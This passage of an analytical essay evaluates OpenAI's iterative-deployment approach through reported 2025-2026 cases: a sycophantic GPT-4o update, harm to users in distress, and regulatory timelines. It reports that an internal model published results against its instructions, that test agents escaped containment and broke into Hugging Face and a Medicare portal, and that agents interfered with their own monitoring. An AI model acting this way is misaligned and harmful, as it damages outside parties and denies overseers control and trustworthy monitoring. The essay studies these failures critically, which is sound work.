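2. *Reach.* The fix protects every affected user, including people who stay on an older model or use it through another company's product. A developer that has published a model's weights can't meet this condition, because it cannot recall them.
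3. *Permanence.* The failure does not return in later models.

Speed matters because harm accumulates until the fix arrives:

harm before correction = failure rate × usage × (detection time + correction time)

If a fault seriously harms one user in a million each week, and 500 million people use the product weekly, it harms 500 people a week. The total is about 360 people if the developer finds and fixes the fault in five days, and about 14,300 if that takes 200 days. These estimates assume a constant failure rate and a complete fix. After a partial fix, some harm would continue.

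### How much time OpenAI has between models

| Model | Release date | Days since the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 126 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 49 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 56 |

The median interval between model releases is 77 days and the average is 78, so a new model will usually come out before a feedback loop longer than about eleven weeks is complete. Counting smaller releases such as GPT-5.1 would make the intervals shorter.

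Engineers have to apply a lesson before they finish training and testing the next model, so the deadline for a fix falls before the release date. OpenAI now releases two or three models in the time it once took to prepare GPT-4 for release after training it. A failure that first appears halfway between two releases also leaves engineers only half the interval to fix it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

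On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal, a score that steers a model during training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which often favor agreement. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

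Before release, the company's automated tests of the update generally looked good. The small number of users who got it in an A/B test against the old version also seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reported that these users were more likely to come back every day.

Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI relied on users' feedback instead and later called this the wrong decision. Its launch process had no test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss it.

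A larger trial would not have helped, because OpenAI was measuring how much people approved of the model, and the fault was that the model sought too much approval. The results could therefore improve as the fault got worse. John Wentworth describes the same problem with an executive who rewarded developers for a clean error dashboard.

Users complained almost immediately after the release. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The failure lasted about five days from the first affected user to the last, in a product that 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

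OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the metrics looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

OpenAI removed the most obvious flattery in five days, which is impressively fast and supports the doctrine, but it left a milder form in place. Altman said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that these included the March version OpenAI had just restored. The company did not want to go back further and lose March's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

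### Users in emotional distress

That milder form is part of a more serious failure, in which ChatGPT encouraged delusions, made users more dependent on it, or responded badly to people thinking about suicide.

OpenAI's staff had anticipated some of this. In 2020, when the company sold its technology to Replika, an app for creating AI companions, the policy researcher Gretchen Krueger tested how the model handled questions about suicide and eating disorders, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some harm to users, she told Hill and Valentino-DeVries, "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The doctrine's case for release is that nobody can foresee some failures, which does little to excuse problems OpenAI's staff had already found.

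In March 2025 Altman and other executives received a wave of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the emails put the behaviour "on our radar".

That same month, researchers at OpenAI and MIT published a study in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though unhappy people may also turn to a chatbot more. The researchers suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some colleagues thought the study was too small and loosely designed, and that the idea lapsed for months.

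OpenAI also could not tell how common the problem was. Its investigators searched conversations for fraud, influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

In April a 16-year-old Californian, Adam Raine, died by suicide after discussing it with ChatGPT. The chatbot had sometimes suggested a crisis line but had also discouraged him from telling his family. His parents sued in August. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports that OpenAI denied responsibility and blamed his "misuse" of the product. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts that news reports about chatbots and delusions went from a few to a great many over the summer. The New York Times eventually found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases don't show how many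 of the crises would have happened without ChatGPT.

The company's main responses came between August and October:

- On 4 August, in OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency. It introduced reminders to take breaks.
- On 7 August GPT-5 became the default model. OpenAI later estimated that it gave over 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o.
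- On 26 August, in OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), the company acknowledged that a model's safety training can degrade over a long conversation. ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline at first and break its own rules many messages later.
- On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) set out a 120-day plan. It included sending conversations that showed acute distress to reasoning models and alerting parents if a teenager with a linked account seemed to be in danger.
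- On 3 October OpenAI updated GPT-5, after work with more than 170 mental health experts.

### What OpenAI measured

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which OpenAI published on 27 October 2025, contains the company's first estimates of how many users were affected and how much its models had improved.

| Area | Share of weekly users showing signs | Fall in poor responses in real use, compared with GPT-5 of 15 August | Fall in poor responses to hard cases, as judged by clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
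|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | About 80% | 42% |

ChatGPT has about 800 million weekly users, so these shares come to roughly 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some in more than one group. These people showed signs of a problem that ChatGPT may or may not have caused or worsened.

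The two sets of reductions don't match well. If GPT-5 gave 25% fewer poor responses than GPT-4o, and the October update removed 65% of those that remained, the total reduction from GPT-4o would be about 74%. Clinicians found a 39% reduction for psychosis and mania. This may be because they reviewed especially hard conversations, or because the grading differed. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

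OpenAI's automated tests showed the largest improvement. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August model gave acceptable answers on 27% of a new set of mental health cases, and the October model on 93%. But OpenAI had built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, which favours any new model. If two models each failed on 10% of conversations, but never on the same ones, they would be equally safe overall, yet on a test made entirely of the first model's failures, the first would score 0% and the second 100%. The October model probably was safer, since clinicians also preferred it, but the 66-point rise exaggerates the improvement.

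The test did not exist when the August model came out. After the April rollback, OpenAI had promised to treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and a low score on a test like this might have counted as one.

### Days against months

| | GPT-4o update | Harm to users in distress |
|---|---|---|
| First clear sign to OpenAI | 25 to 27 April 2025 | March 2025 |
| First measure | 27 April | 4 August |
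| Main fix | 28 to 29 April | 3 October |
| Faulty version withdrawn from ChatGPT | 29 April | 13 February 2026 |
| Time from first sign or release to main fix | About 5 days | 6 to 7 months |

The harm from the distress problem depends on the total delay before it was corrected. Counted from the emails in March, that delay was about forty times as long as in the April case, and it probably began well before then, when the first user got into trouble. If OpenAI only understood the problem in the summer, it was slower to detect it and faster to correct it, but the total delay was no shorter.

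The April failure was easy to notice because it affected almost everyone, and people posted mocking examples online. It was also easy to reverse, since OpenAI had an earlier version ready. Distress affected a small share of users, in private and often over weeks of conversation, and they were sometimes the least able to recognise that anything was wrong. OpenAI also had no safe earlier version to restore, so it had to define the problem, recruit clinicians, build tests and retrain the model.

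These are good reasons for slowness, but they also make the case fit the sceptic's prediction that developers fix mild, visible failures quickly and severe, hidden ones slowly. This is one pair of cases, both caused by excessive agreement, so it can't establish a general pattern. Still, the supporters' best answer to the sceptic was that severe harm attracts attention. Here it did, but months after the first deaths and hospital stays, and mostly from families, reporters and lawyers.

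Demand for the old behaviour delayed the repair further. When GPT-5 launched, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, then brought it back for paying customers who missed its warmth. In October, Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by year-end. A product team that measures success by how often users return has a reason to restore some of the behaviour the safety team removed.

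OpenAI tried to protect people who stayed on GPT-4o with a router that moved conversations showing acute distress to a newer model, as its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes. This protects only users whose distress the router detects. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* reported on Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old who died in November 2025, a month after the October update. His mother's lawsuit alleges that he was using the older model and that it encouraged his suicide, which would mean that the existing fix had not reached him.

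By January 2026, 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o each day, according to OpenAI (2026). That is likely still hundreds of thousands of people, since hundreds of millions use ChatGPT daily. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February but left it available through the API, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Outside companies can therefore still build products on it without ChatGPT's break reminders or parental alerts, so the reach condition, taken strictly, remains unmet.

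### Adler's demand for proof

On 14 October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would soon allow erotic conversations for adults. Steven Adler, who had led product safety at the company in 2021, objected in a New York Times essay. His central point, which Tangermann quotes in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users*, was that OpenAI should "prove it" because people deserve more than a company's word.

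Adler had reasons for distrust. In *Moral hazard*, the edited version of his essay published by DT Next, he noted that OpenAI had released the April update without testing for sycophancy, a well-known risk that anyone could test for with less than $10 of computing power. He proposed regular public reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other kinds of safety.

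OpenAI's October figures came out the same week. Adler called them a great first step but complained that the company had given no rates from earlier months. The complaint was partly unfair, because OpenAI did compare the share of poor responses with August's. But it did not show whether the share of users in distress had risen or fallen, and it had published no figure from the spring, when the problem was growing. It also warned that future measurements might not be directly comparable with past ones, which would make the trend Adler wanted hard to establish.

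Later evidence goes further toward meeting his demand. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026) describes short safety notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. OpenAI had admitted the weakness in long conversations almost nine months earlier and had released three major models in between. Safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%, but OpenAI did not give the starting rate, so the rise could have been from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

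In September OpenAI released an open set of tests, described in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). This is the most useful reply to Adler, because outsiders can run the same tests on each new model without relying on the company's account. But the tests grade what a model writes and do not measure what happens to the people who read it.

### The position in late 2026

Independent research suggests that much of the improvement has lasted. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, cites a study from City University of New York and King's College London that found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. OpenAI had made its later models warmer to satisfy people who missed GPT-4o,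 which could easily have brought the old failure back. These results are the best evidence in this case for the permanence condition and for the doctrine's premise that lessons carry over.

OpenAI also reported that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. That is a large gain, but even a 1% failure rate adds up over a long conversation. If each response had an independent 1% chance of breaking the policies, about 63% of 100-response conversations would include at least one violation. Violations probably cluster in fewer conversations than that, and many may be minor.

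User growth also offsets some of the progress. ChatGPT went from about 800 million weekly users in late 2025 to more than a billion by September 2026. With 25% more users and everything else unchanged, a 65% fall in the rate of poor responses reduces their number by 56%.

Protection for teenagers looks weaker. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report of failures in the alerts that OpenAI had introduced the year before. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) says that Common Sense Media, which had found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o in 2025, tested ChatGPT for Teens extensively and concluded that it failed in five key areas.

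In October the parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, sued OpenAI over his death on 22 April 2026, more than two months after the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports their allegations that he asked the chatbot about ending his life 23 days before he died and that nobody warned them. No court has tested these claims. If they are true, the failure continued after OpenAI retired GPT-4o and retrained its successors.

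The lawsuits may eventually reveal more about OpenAI's delays than its own posts do. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that a California court coordinated twelve cases against the company in February. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment until the facts emerge. Those facts could include internal messages showing when employees first recognised each problem and what they did next.

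### Why fixing failures may not reduce their number

A developer might fix every failure it finds and still not make its products safer. Software companies patch security holes all the time, but new features introduce new ones, so the total may not fall.

A simple model shows how this could happen with AI. Suppose each release adds *a* new failures, and before the next release the developer fixes a fraction *f* of all the failures present. If *a* and *f* stay constant, the number present just after each release settles at

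N = a ÷ f

If each release adds 20 new failures and the developer fixes half of all failures each cycle, N is 40. The developer fixes 20 failures per cycle, but users still face 40 after every release. An outsider who saw only the growing list of repairs would think the product was getting safer. Releasing twice as often might halve the fraction fixed, since engineers would have half the time, and N would then double to 80. If the smaller releases also brought half as many new failures, as a supporter of the doctrine would hope, N would stay at 40.

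Retraining a model can do more than patching a line of code, because it may correct a whole family of failures at once. The October 2025 update is encouraging because OpenAI intended it mainly to help people in distress, yet scores rose in 12 of the 13 categories of forbidden content that OpenAI reported, including harassment and hate. But the score for extremism fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, and the rate of false answers on a separate test of factual questions rose from 49% to 52%.

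New failures keep appearing, though. The April update became sycophantic because it combined changes that had each seemed harmless, and GPT-5.1 introduced calculator hacking soon after the October repairs. If the stakes rise as OpenAI expects, even a constant number of failures would become more dangerous, because a fault in an agent that can delete files or break into other computers does more damage than one in a chatbot that gives advice.

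## Failures during internal testing and use in 2026

Several of OpenAI's most serious failures in 2026 came from models running inside the company, whereas the GPT-4o failures began in a product that hundreds of millions of people used. OpenAI presented its handling of one of these internal models as a success for iterative deployment.

This was a new use of the term. In 2023 OpenAI wanted to gain experience with its systems "in the real world". In a passage of the 2025 text that Mowshowitz quoted, it valued steady progress for "making it possible for the world to experience incrementally better capabilities". The world doesn't experience a model that only employees use. If internal use counts as deployment, the company's internal failures also belong in the doctrine's record, including two cases in which its agents got into other organisations' computers.

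### The July 2026 post

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI published a post about a general-purpose model it had designed to work alone for very long periods.

1. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model took unwanted actions that existing evaluations had not captured. In one case it published a research result on a public website, although its instructions were to report only to staff.
2. OpenAI paused access.
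3. It built new evaluations from the failures it had seen, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long tasks.
4. It added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would approve.
5. It replayed a small set of the earlier cases with the new safeguards in place. They caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity.
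6. It restored limited access, and had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since.

OpenAI concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", since no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

The sequence fits well with the doctrine's account of learning. Internal use exposed failures that tests had missed, and OpenAI changed both the model and its safeguards before giving anyone else access. But OpenAI gave no date for the first failure or the pause, so outsiders can't calculate how long detection or correction took. It also did not quantify "considerably more". The replay used cases the company already knew about, and OpenAI noted that the model would not always repeat the same behaviour in them.

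A footnote describes what happened to the published result, which was a better method for a public contest in training a small language model. OpenAI quickly withdrew it, but other participants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cited it. One of the six came from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the contest. No harm came of this, and the contestants may have welcomed the method. Still, the case shows a limit to correction, because repairing the model could not undo what it had already done, just as OpenAI could not recall GPT-2 once people had downloaded it.

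### Whether this refines the doctrine or changes it

Internal use can be called a refinement of iterative deployment because OpenAI has long favoured starting with a small group of users, and its own staff are the smallest group available. Staff can report problems in detail, and the company can switch the model off at once. OpenAI also wrote in the July post that lessons from limited use should go into stronger safeguards "before access expands", which makes internal use a first stage of release.

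Internal use provides only one of the two benefits the doctrine relies on. The developer learns, while society gets no chance to adapt because outsiders can read about the model but cannot try it. The developer also learns less than it would from public use, because its staff do not include scammers or teenagers in distress. A good record among employees is therefore weak evidence of how the model will treat or serve such people.

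Models used only internally also get less outside scrutiny. Users, reporters and families drew attention to the ChatGPT failures of 2025, but they cannot examine a model that stays inside the company.

The wider July sense of iterative deployment refines the doctrine for models that are headed for public release, but changes it for models that are never released. A developer that used ever stronger models internally for five years and released none would be practising iterative deployment in this sense, even though the doctrine rejects building in private. The possibility is not far-fetched. The model in the Australian case described below was experimental, and OpenAI did not intend to release it, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

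OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, distinguishes more carefully than the company had before between research, internal deployment and external deployment, and gives each stage its own protections. Under that scheme, the contest episode counts as research because it happened during an internal evaluation, not while staff were using the model for their work. The two intrusions that affected outsiders also happened during training or testing. OpenAI could fairly say that it had not deployed those models in any sense, but then it could no longer use the contest episode as evidence for iterative deployment.

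### Two intrusions

In June, an OpenAI agent researching public medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
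| Intrusion | 11 to 13 July 2026 | 18 June 2026 |
| Victim noticed | By 16 July, when it disclosed the intrusion | Only after OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI recognised its agents' role | 19 to 20 July | By 12 August |
| OpenAI told the victim | 20 July | 10 September |
| Public learned of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 23 September |
| Time from start to OpenAI's recognition | 8 to 9 days | About 8 weeks |
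| Time from start to telling the victim | 9 days | About 12 weeks |

The Hugging Face dates come from a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, and from Avcioglu's (2026) Anadolu news agency report, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the dates of the Medicare intrusion and the email, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. The August date comes from documents that an Australian minister tabled in parliament, summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The documents put the intrusion in the early morning of 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

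Both victims suffered fairly limited harm. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reported that Hugging Face lost four private code repositories but said the only customer content the agents had reached was five datasets. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had seen patient records on the Australian government's health portal. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Australia's defence minister said the portal held only aggregated data. The intrusions were serious mainly because OpenAI neither intended nor stopped them.

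### Warnings that came in time

Milder versions of the failure appeared before the Hugging Face intrusion, as the doctrine predicts. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), an Axios report on the company's technical account, states that an internal team saw agents going online without permission about a month before a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff investigated the alert and decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The intrusion began two weeks later. OpenAI conceded that, in hindsight, "some early signals" could have led it to respond earlier.

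This is bad for the doctrine because there were warnings, and people with the authority to act saw at least one of them and carried on. Critics of the continuity assumption fear a different failure, in which capability jumps past every warning. OpenAI missed two chances here, which is closer to what Barak's commenter had imagined, an industry that gets many chances and misses them all.

Two of Reuters' sources said OpenAI realised that its agent was responsible for the intrusion only after Hugging Face, the victim, published a post about it on 16 July. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not say what they were. Eight or nine days is quick compared with the months it took to deal with users in distress, though a company that has been broken into has good reason to look for the cause.

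The Medicare case fits the sceptic's prediction better. Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the intrusion for eight weeks. OpenAI found it because the Hugging Face case had prompted the company to review its earlier training and testing, so without that first scandal the Medicare case might still be unknown.

The scale of the review, which covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" according to the tabled documents, helps explain the delay. Like a wide release, internal testing at this scale produces rare failures, but it lacks the millions of users who might notice them. Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from simultaneous tests.

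### How well the corrections worked

Hugging Face had already contained the intrusion and called the FBI by the time OpenAI understood what had happened. OpenAI promised to correct its own testing with better isolation, tighter access and more monitoring.

OpenAI's new monitoring has performed well in early results. When OpenAI replayed the July activity with the monitoring in place, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left their test environment, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* also reports a new incident in September, when a model in training reached the internet. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, OpenAI took about ten days from the first breakout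 attempts to recognize what its agents had done.

The September case is stronger evidence than the replay, because OpenAI had not built its monitoring around it. But the case also means containment had failed again. According to IBTimes UK, California alleges in a lawsuit that the training run continued for another two hours before people intervened. If so, most of the remaining delay was in acting on the alert, which was also the weak point on 27 June.

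In the Medicare case, the weakness was in a portal run by Services Australia, so the agency could not begin repairs until OpenAI told it about the problem. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not write to the agency until 10 September. During those four weeks, the agency had no reason to look for the weakness, and somebody with worse intentions could also have found it.

Australia caused some of the later delay. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff saw it about a day and a half later, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI still accepted that its response had been poor and apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It had released two major models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, between the intrusion and the email, so the loop fails the speed condition.

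It is too early to say whether the corrections will last. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), the Associated Press's account of the lawsuit, says OpenAI reported in October that agents used internally had been able to interfere with their own monitoring. One of Reuters' sources had described monitoring systems being disconnected in tests before July. The details may differ, but the same general kind of problem seems to have returned after the summer's corrections.

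### What outsiders could see

There is usually no independent record of an internal model's failures to compare with the developer's own, unless a failure reaches someone outside the company who notices it.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November, alleges that the company publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents but told state investigators of more than 80. If so, the public knew of about a third. The figures count losses of control, not successful attacks, and no court has tested them. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give it detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (CBS News) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort"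 to address the problem, and that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge.

On the same day, OpenAI announced that it was letting four outside organisations examine its work from within. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their first assessments focus on models in training and internal use, which the public cannot observe. Apollo will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months to check, among other claims, the claim that models have not tried to subvert their safeguards during internal use. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors can see unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems.

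Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's pledge in September, which he understood as access equal to an employee's. Under the terms, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Despite these restrictions, a report would be much better evidence than a company's post about itself. It would restore some of the scrutiny that is lost when a model is used internally, but it would not give the public any experience with the model.

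### Do these cases confirm the doctrine?

A supporter can point out that OpenAI encountered these failures before they reached the public. The agents were being tested with reduced safeguards, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident was an unreleased research model. The damage was small enough to repair. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot", published a technical report, paused some training and later withheld a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over similar concerns. If developers are bound to make mistakes with powerful agents, it is better to make them at this level of capability than at a much higher one.

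OpenAI's claim that it found the failures before release holds only for the research model. It released the second model involved at Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 9 July, around the day the agents first tried to break out, and learned what that model could do in that setting only after it had gone on sale. The public version had more safeguards, so the incident does not show that customers were in similar danger.

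The case against the doctrine is that third parties were harmed without any release. OpenAI treats deployment as the point at which a system starts to affect the world, and therefore as the point at which to be careful. Its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the policy for severe risks, follows the same structure. It requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capability, and requires them during development as well only for models at the more dangerous "Critical" level. As of July, OpenAI had not placed any model at the Critical level. But an agent with internet access can affect people during a test, and those people have not chosen to use it and get nothing from it.

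This objection is more persuasive than Soares's, but it does not support late release either, because a developer that built in private would run the same kinds of test on stronger models. The intrusions are a reason to build more slowly, or to prove that a test environment is secure before putting a stronger model in it. After July the company moved some way towards both, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* tied the pace of its development to the state of its safeguards.

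## Whether society adapts in time

The other half of OpenAI's argument is that people who live with weak AI systems will be better prepared for strong ones. In 2023 OpenAI named five things that a gradual transition gives society time to do, but it gave no measure or date for any of them. The table gives an example of a test that someone could run for each. OpenAI has not endorsed these tests.

| OpenAI's wording | A test with a date |
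|---|---|
| "understand what's happening" | In December 2027, more adults than a year earlier pass the same quiz on what the newest models can do |
| "personally experience the benefits and downsides" | By December 2027, most adults have used a model less than a year old |
| "adapt our economy" | By December 2027, most firms that use AI have trained their staff and set rules for its use |
| "put regulation in place" | A regulator can penalise a developer for breaking a safety duty before that developer's models cause serious harm |
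| "figure out what they want" | Voters or legislators decide whether to allow a use of AI before companies sell it widely |

Society could pass some of these tests and fail others. For example, millions of people could use chatbots every day while legislators do nothing, or a parliament could regulate systems that few of its members have tried.

### When the time runs out

Judging whether society adapts in time requires a deadline, and the only one OpenAI gave was that people should work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". In 2025 OpenAI wrote only that iterative deployment would "give society time to adapt to changes". In April 2026 Altman wrote that society has to contend with each level of AI capability in turn and that this "requires time", but he didn't suggest how much.

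*Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) compares AI with the car, which became broadly beneficial because societies developed seat belts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests. That adaptation succeeded, but it was very slow. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, and the US government first required seat belts in new cars in 1968. Countries could survive sixty years of avoidable deaths because no single crash threatened everyone.

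Each danger therefore needs its own deadline. For hacking by AI agents, the deadline could be when a model reaches the "Critical" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, or when a developer's own agents first carry out a serious break-in. By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and OpenAI had early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might be at the Critical level. By either marker, the time to prepare for this danger while the stakes were low was over or nearly over. Job losses and mass persuasion have no such obvious markers, so it is harder to tell whether society is late in adapting to them.

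### How long the laws took

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The table counts the months from then until each measure took effect or is due to.

| Measure | Date | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| EU duties for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 32 |
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 37 |
| EU power to fine those developers | 2 August 2026 | 44 |
| White House accord (voluntary) | 29 September 2026 | 46 |
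| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | 49 |
| EU duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 | 60 (originally 44) |
| EU duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | 68 (originally 56) |

The European Union has gone furthest. The European Commission can now fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million and restrict a model's market access, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). It can also commission independent evaluations with access to source code. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* counts these among the most far-reaching powers any government has claimed over advanced AI.

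The Commission's AI Office began to use its powers within a month. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By late November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced, where these affected the EU, and what they had changed in response. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter urging the EU to follow such questions with evaluations, removal from the market and fines. Its signatories also complained that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and wanted the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

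These laws were formally almost in time for hacking by agents, but in practice they came late. California's law had been in force for six months when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but it did not cover the break-in. The EU's duties already applied, but its power to fine began about three weeks after the break-in. The New York and Illinois laws will take effect in January 2027.

The delayed EU duties are the clearest example of a missed timetable. EU lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk uses by 16 months and those for products by 12, according to The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up enforcement authorities. Sixteen months is about six times the recent interval between OpenAI's releases. Systems already on the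 market when the duties begin are also generally exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, so a company that sells early can avoid rules that a later seller must follow.

EU lawmakers have moved faster against a visible harm. The July 2026 amendments that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December, a little over four months later. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that on the same day the Commission questioned Google, Apple and Meta about the availability of "nudification" apps. This fits the sceptic's prediction that society responds to visible harms, and it shows that the response need not take years once legislators agree on what to stop.

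### The American patchwork

The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to a trade-group count in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The group wants a single national standard, so it has a reason to count generously, and its count does not show how many of the bills address severe risks.

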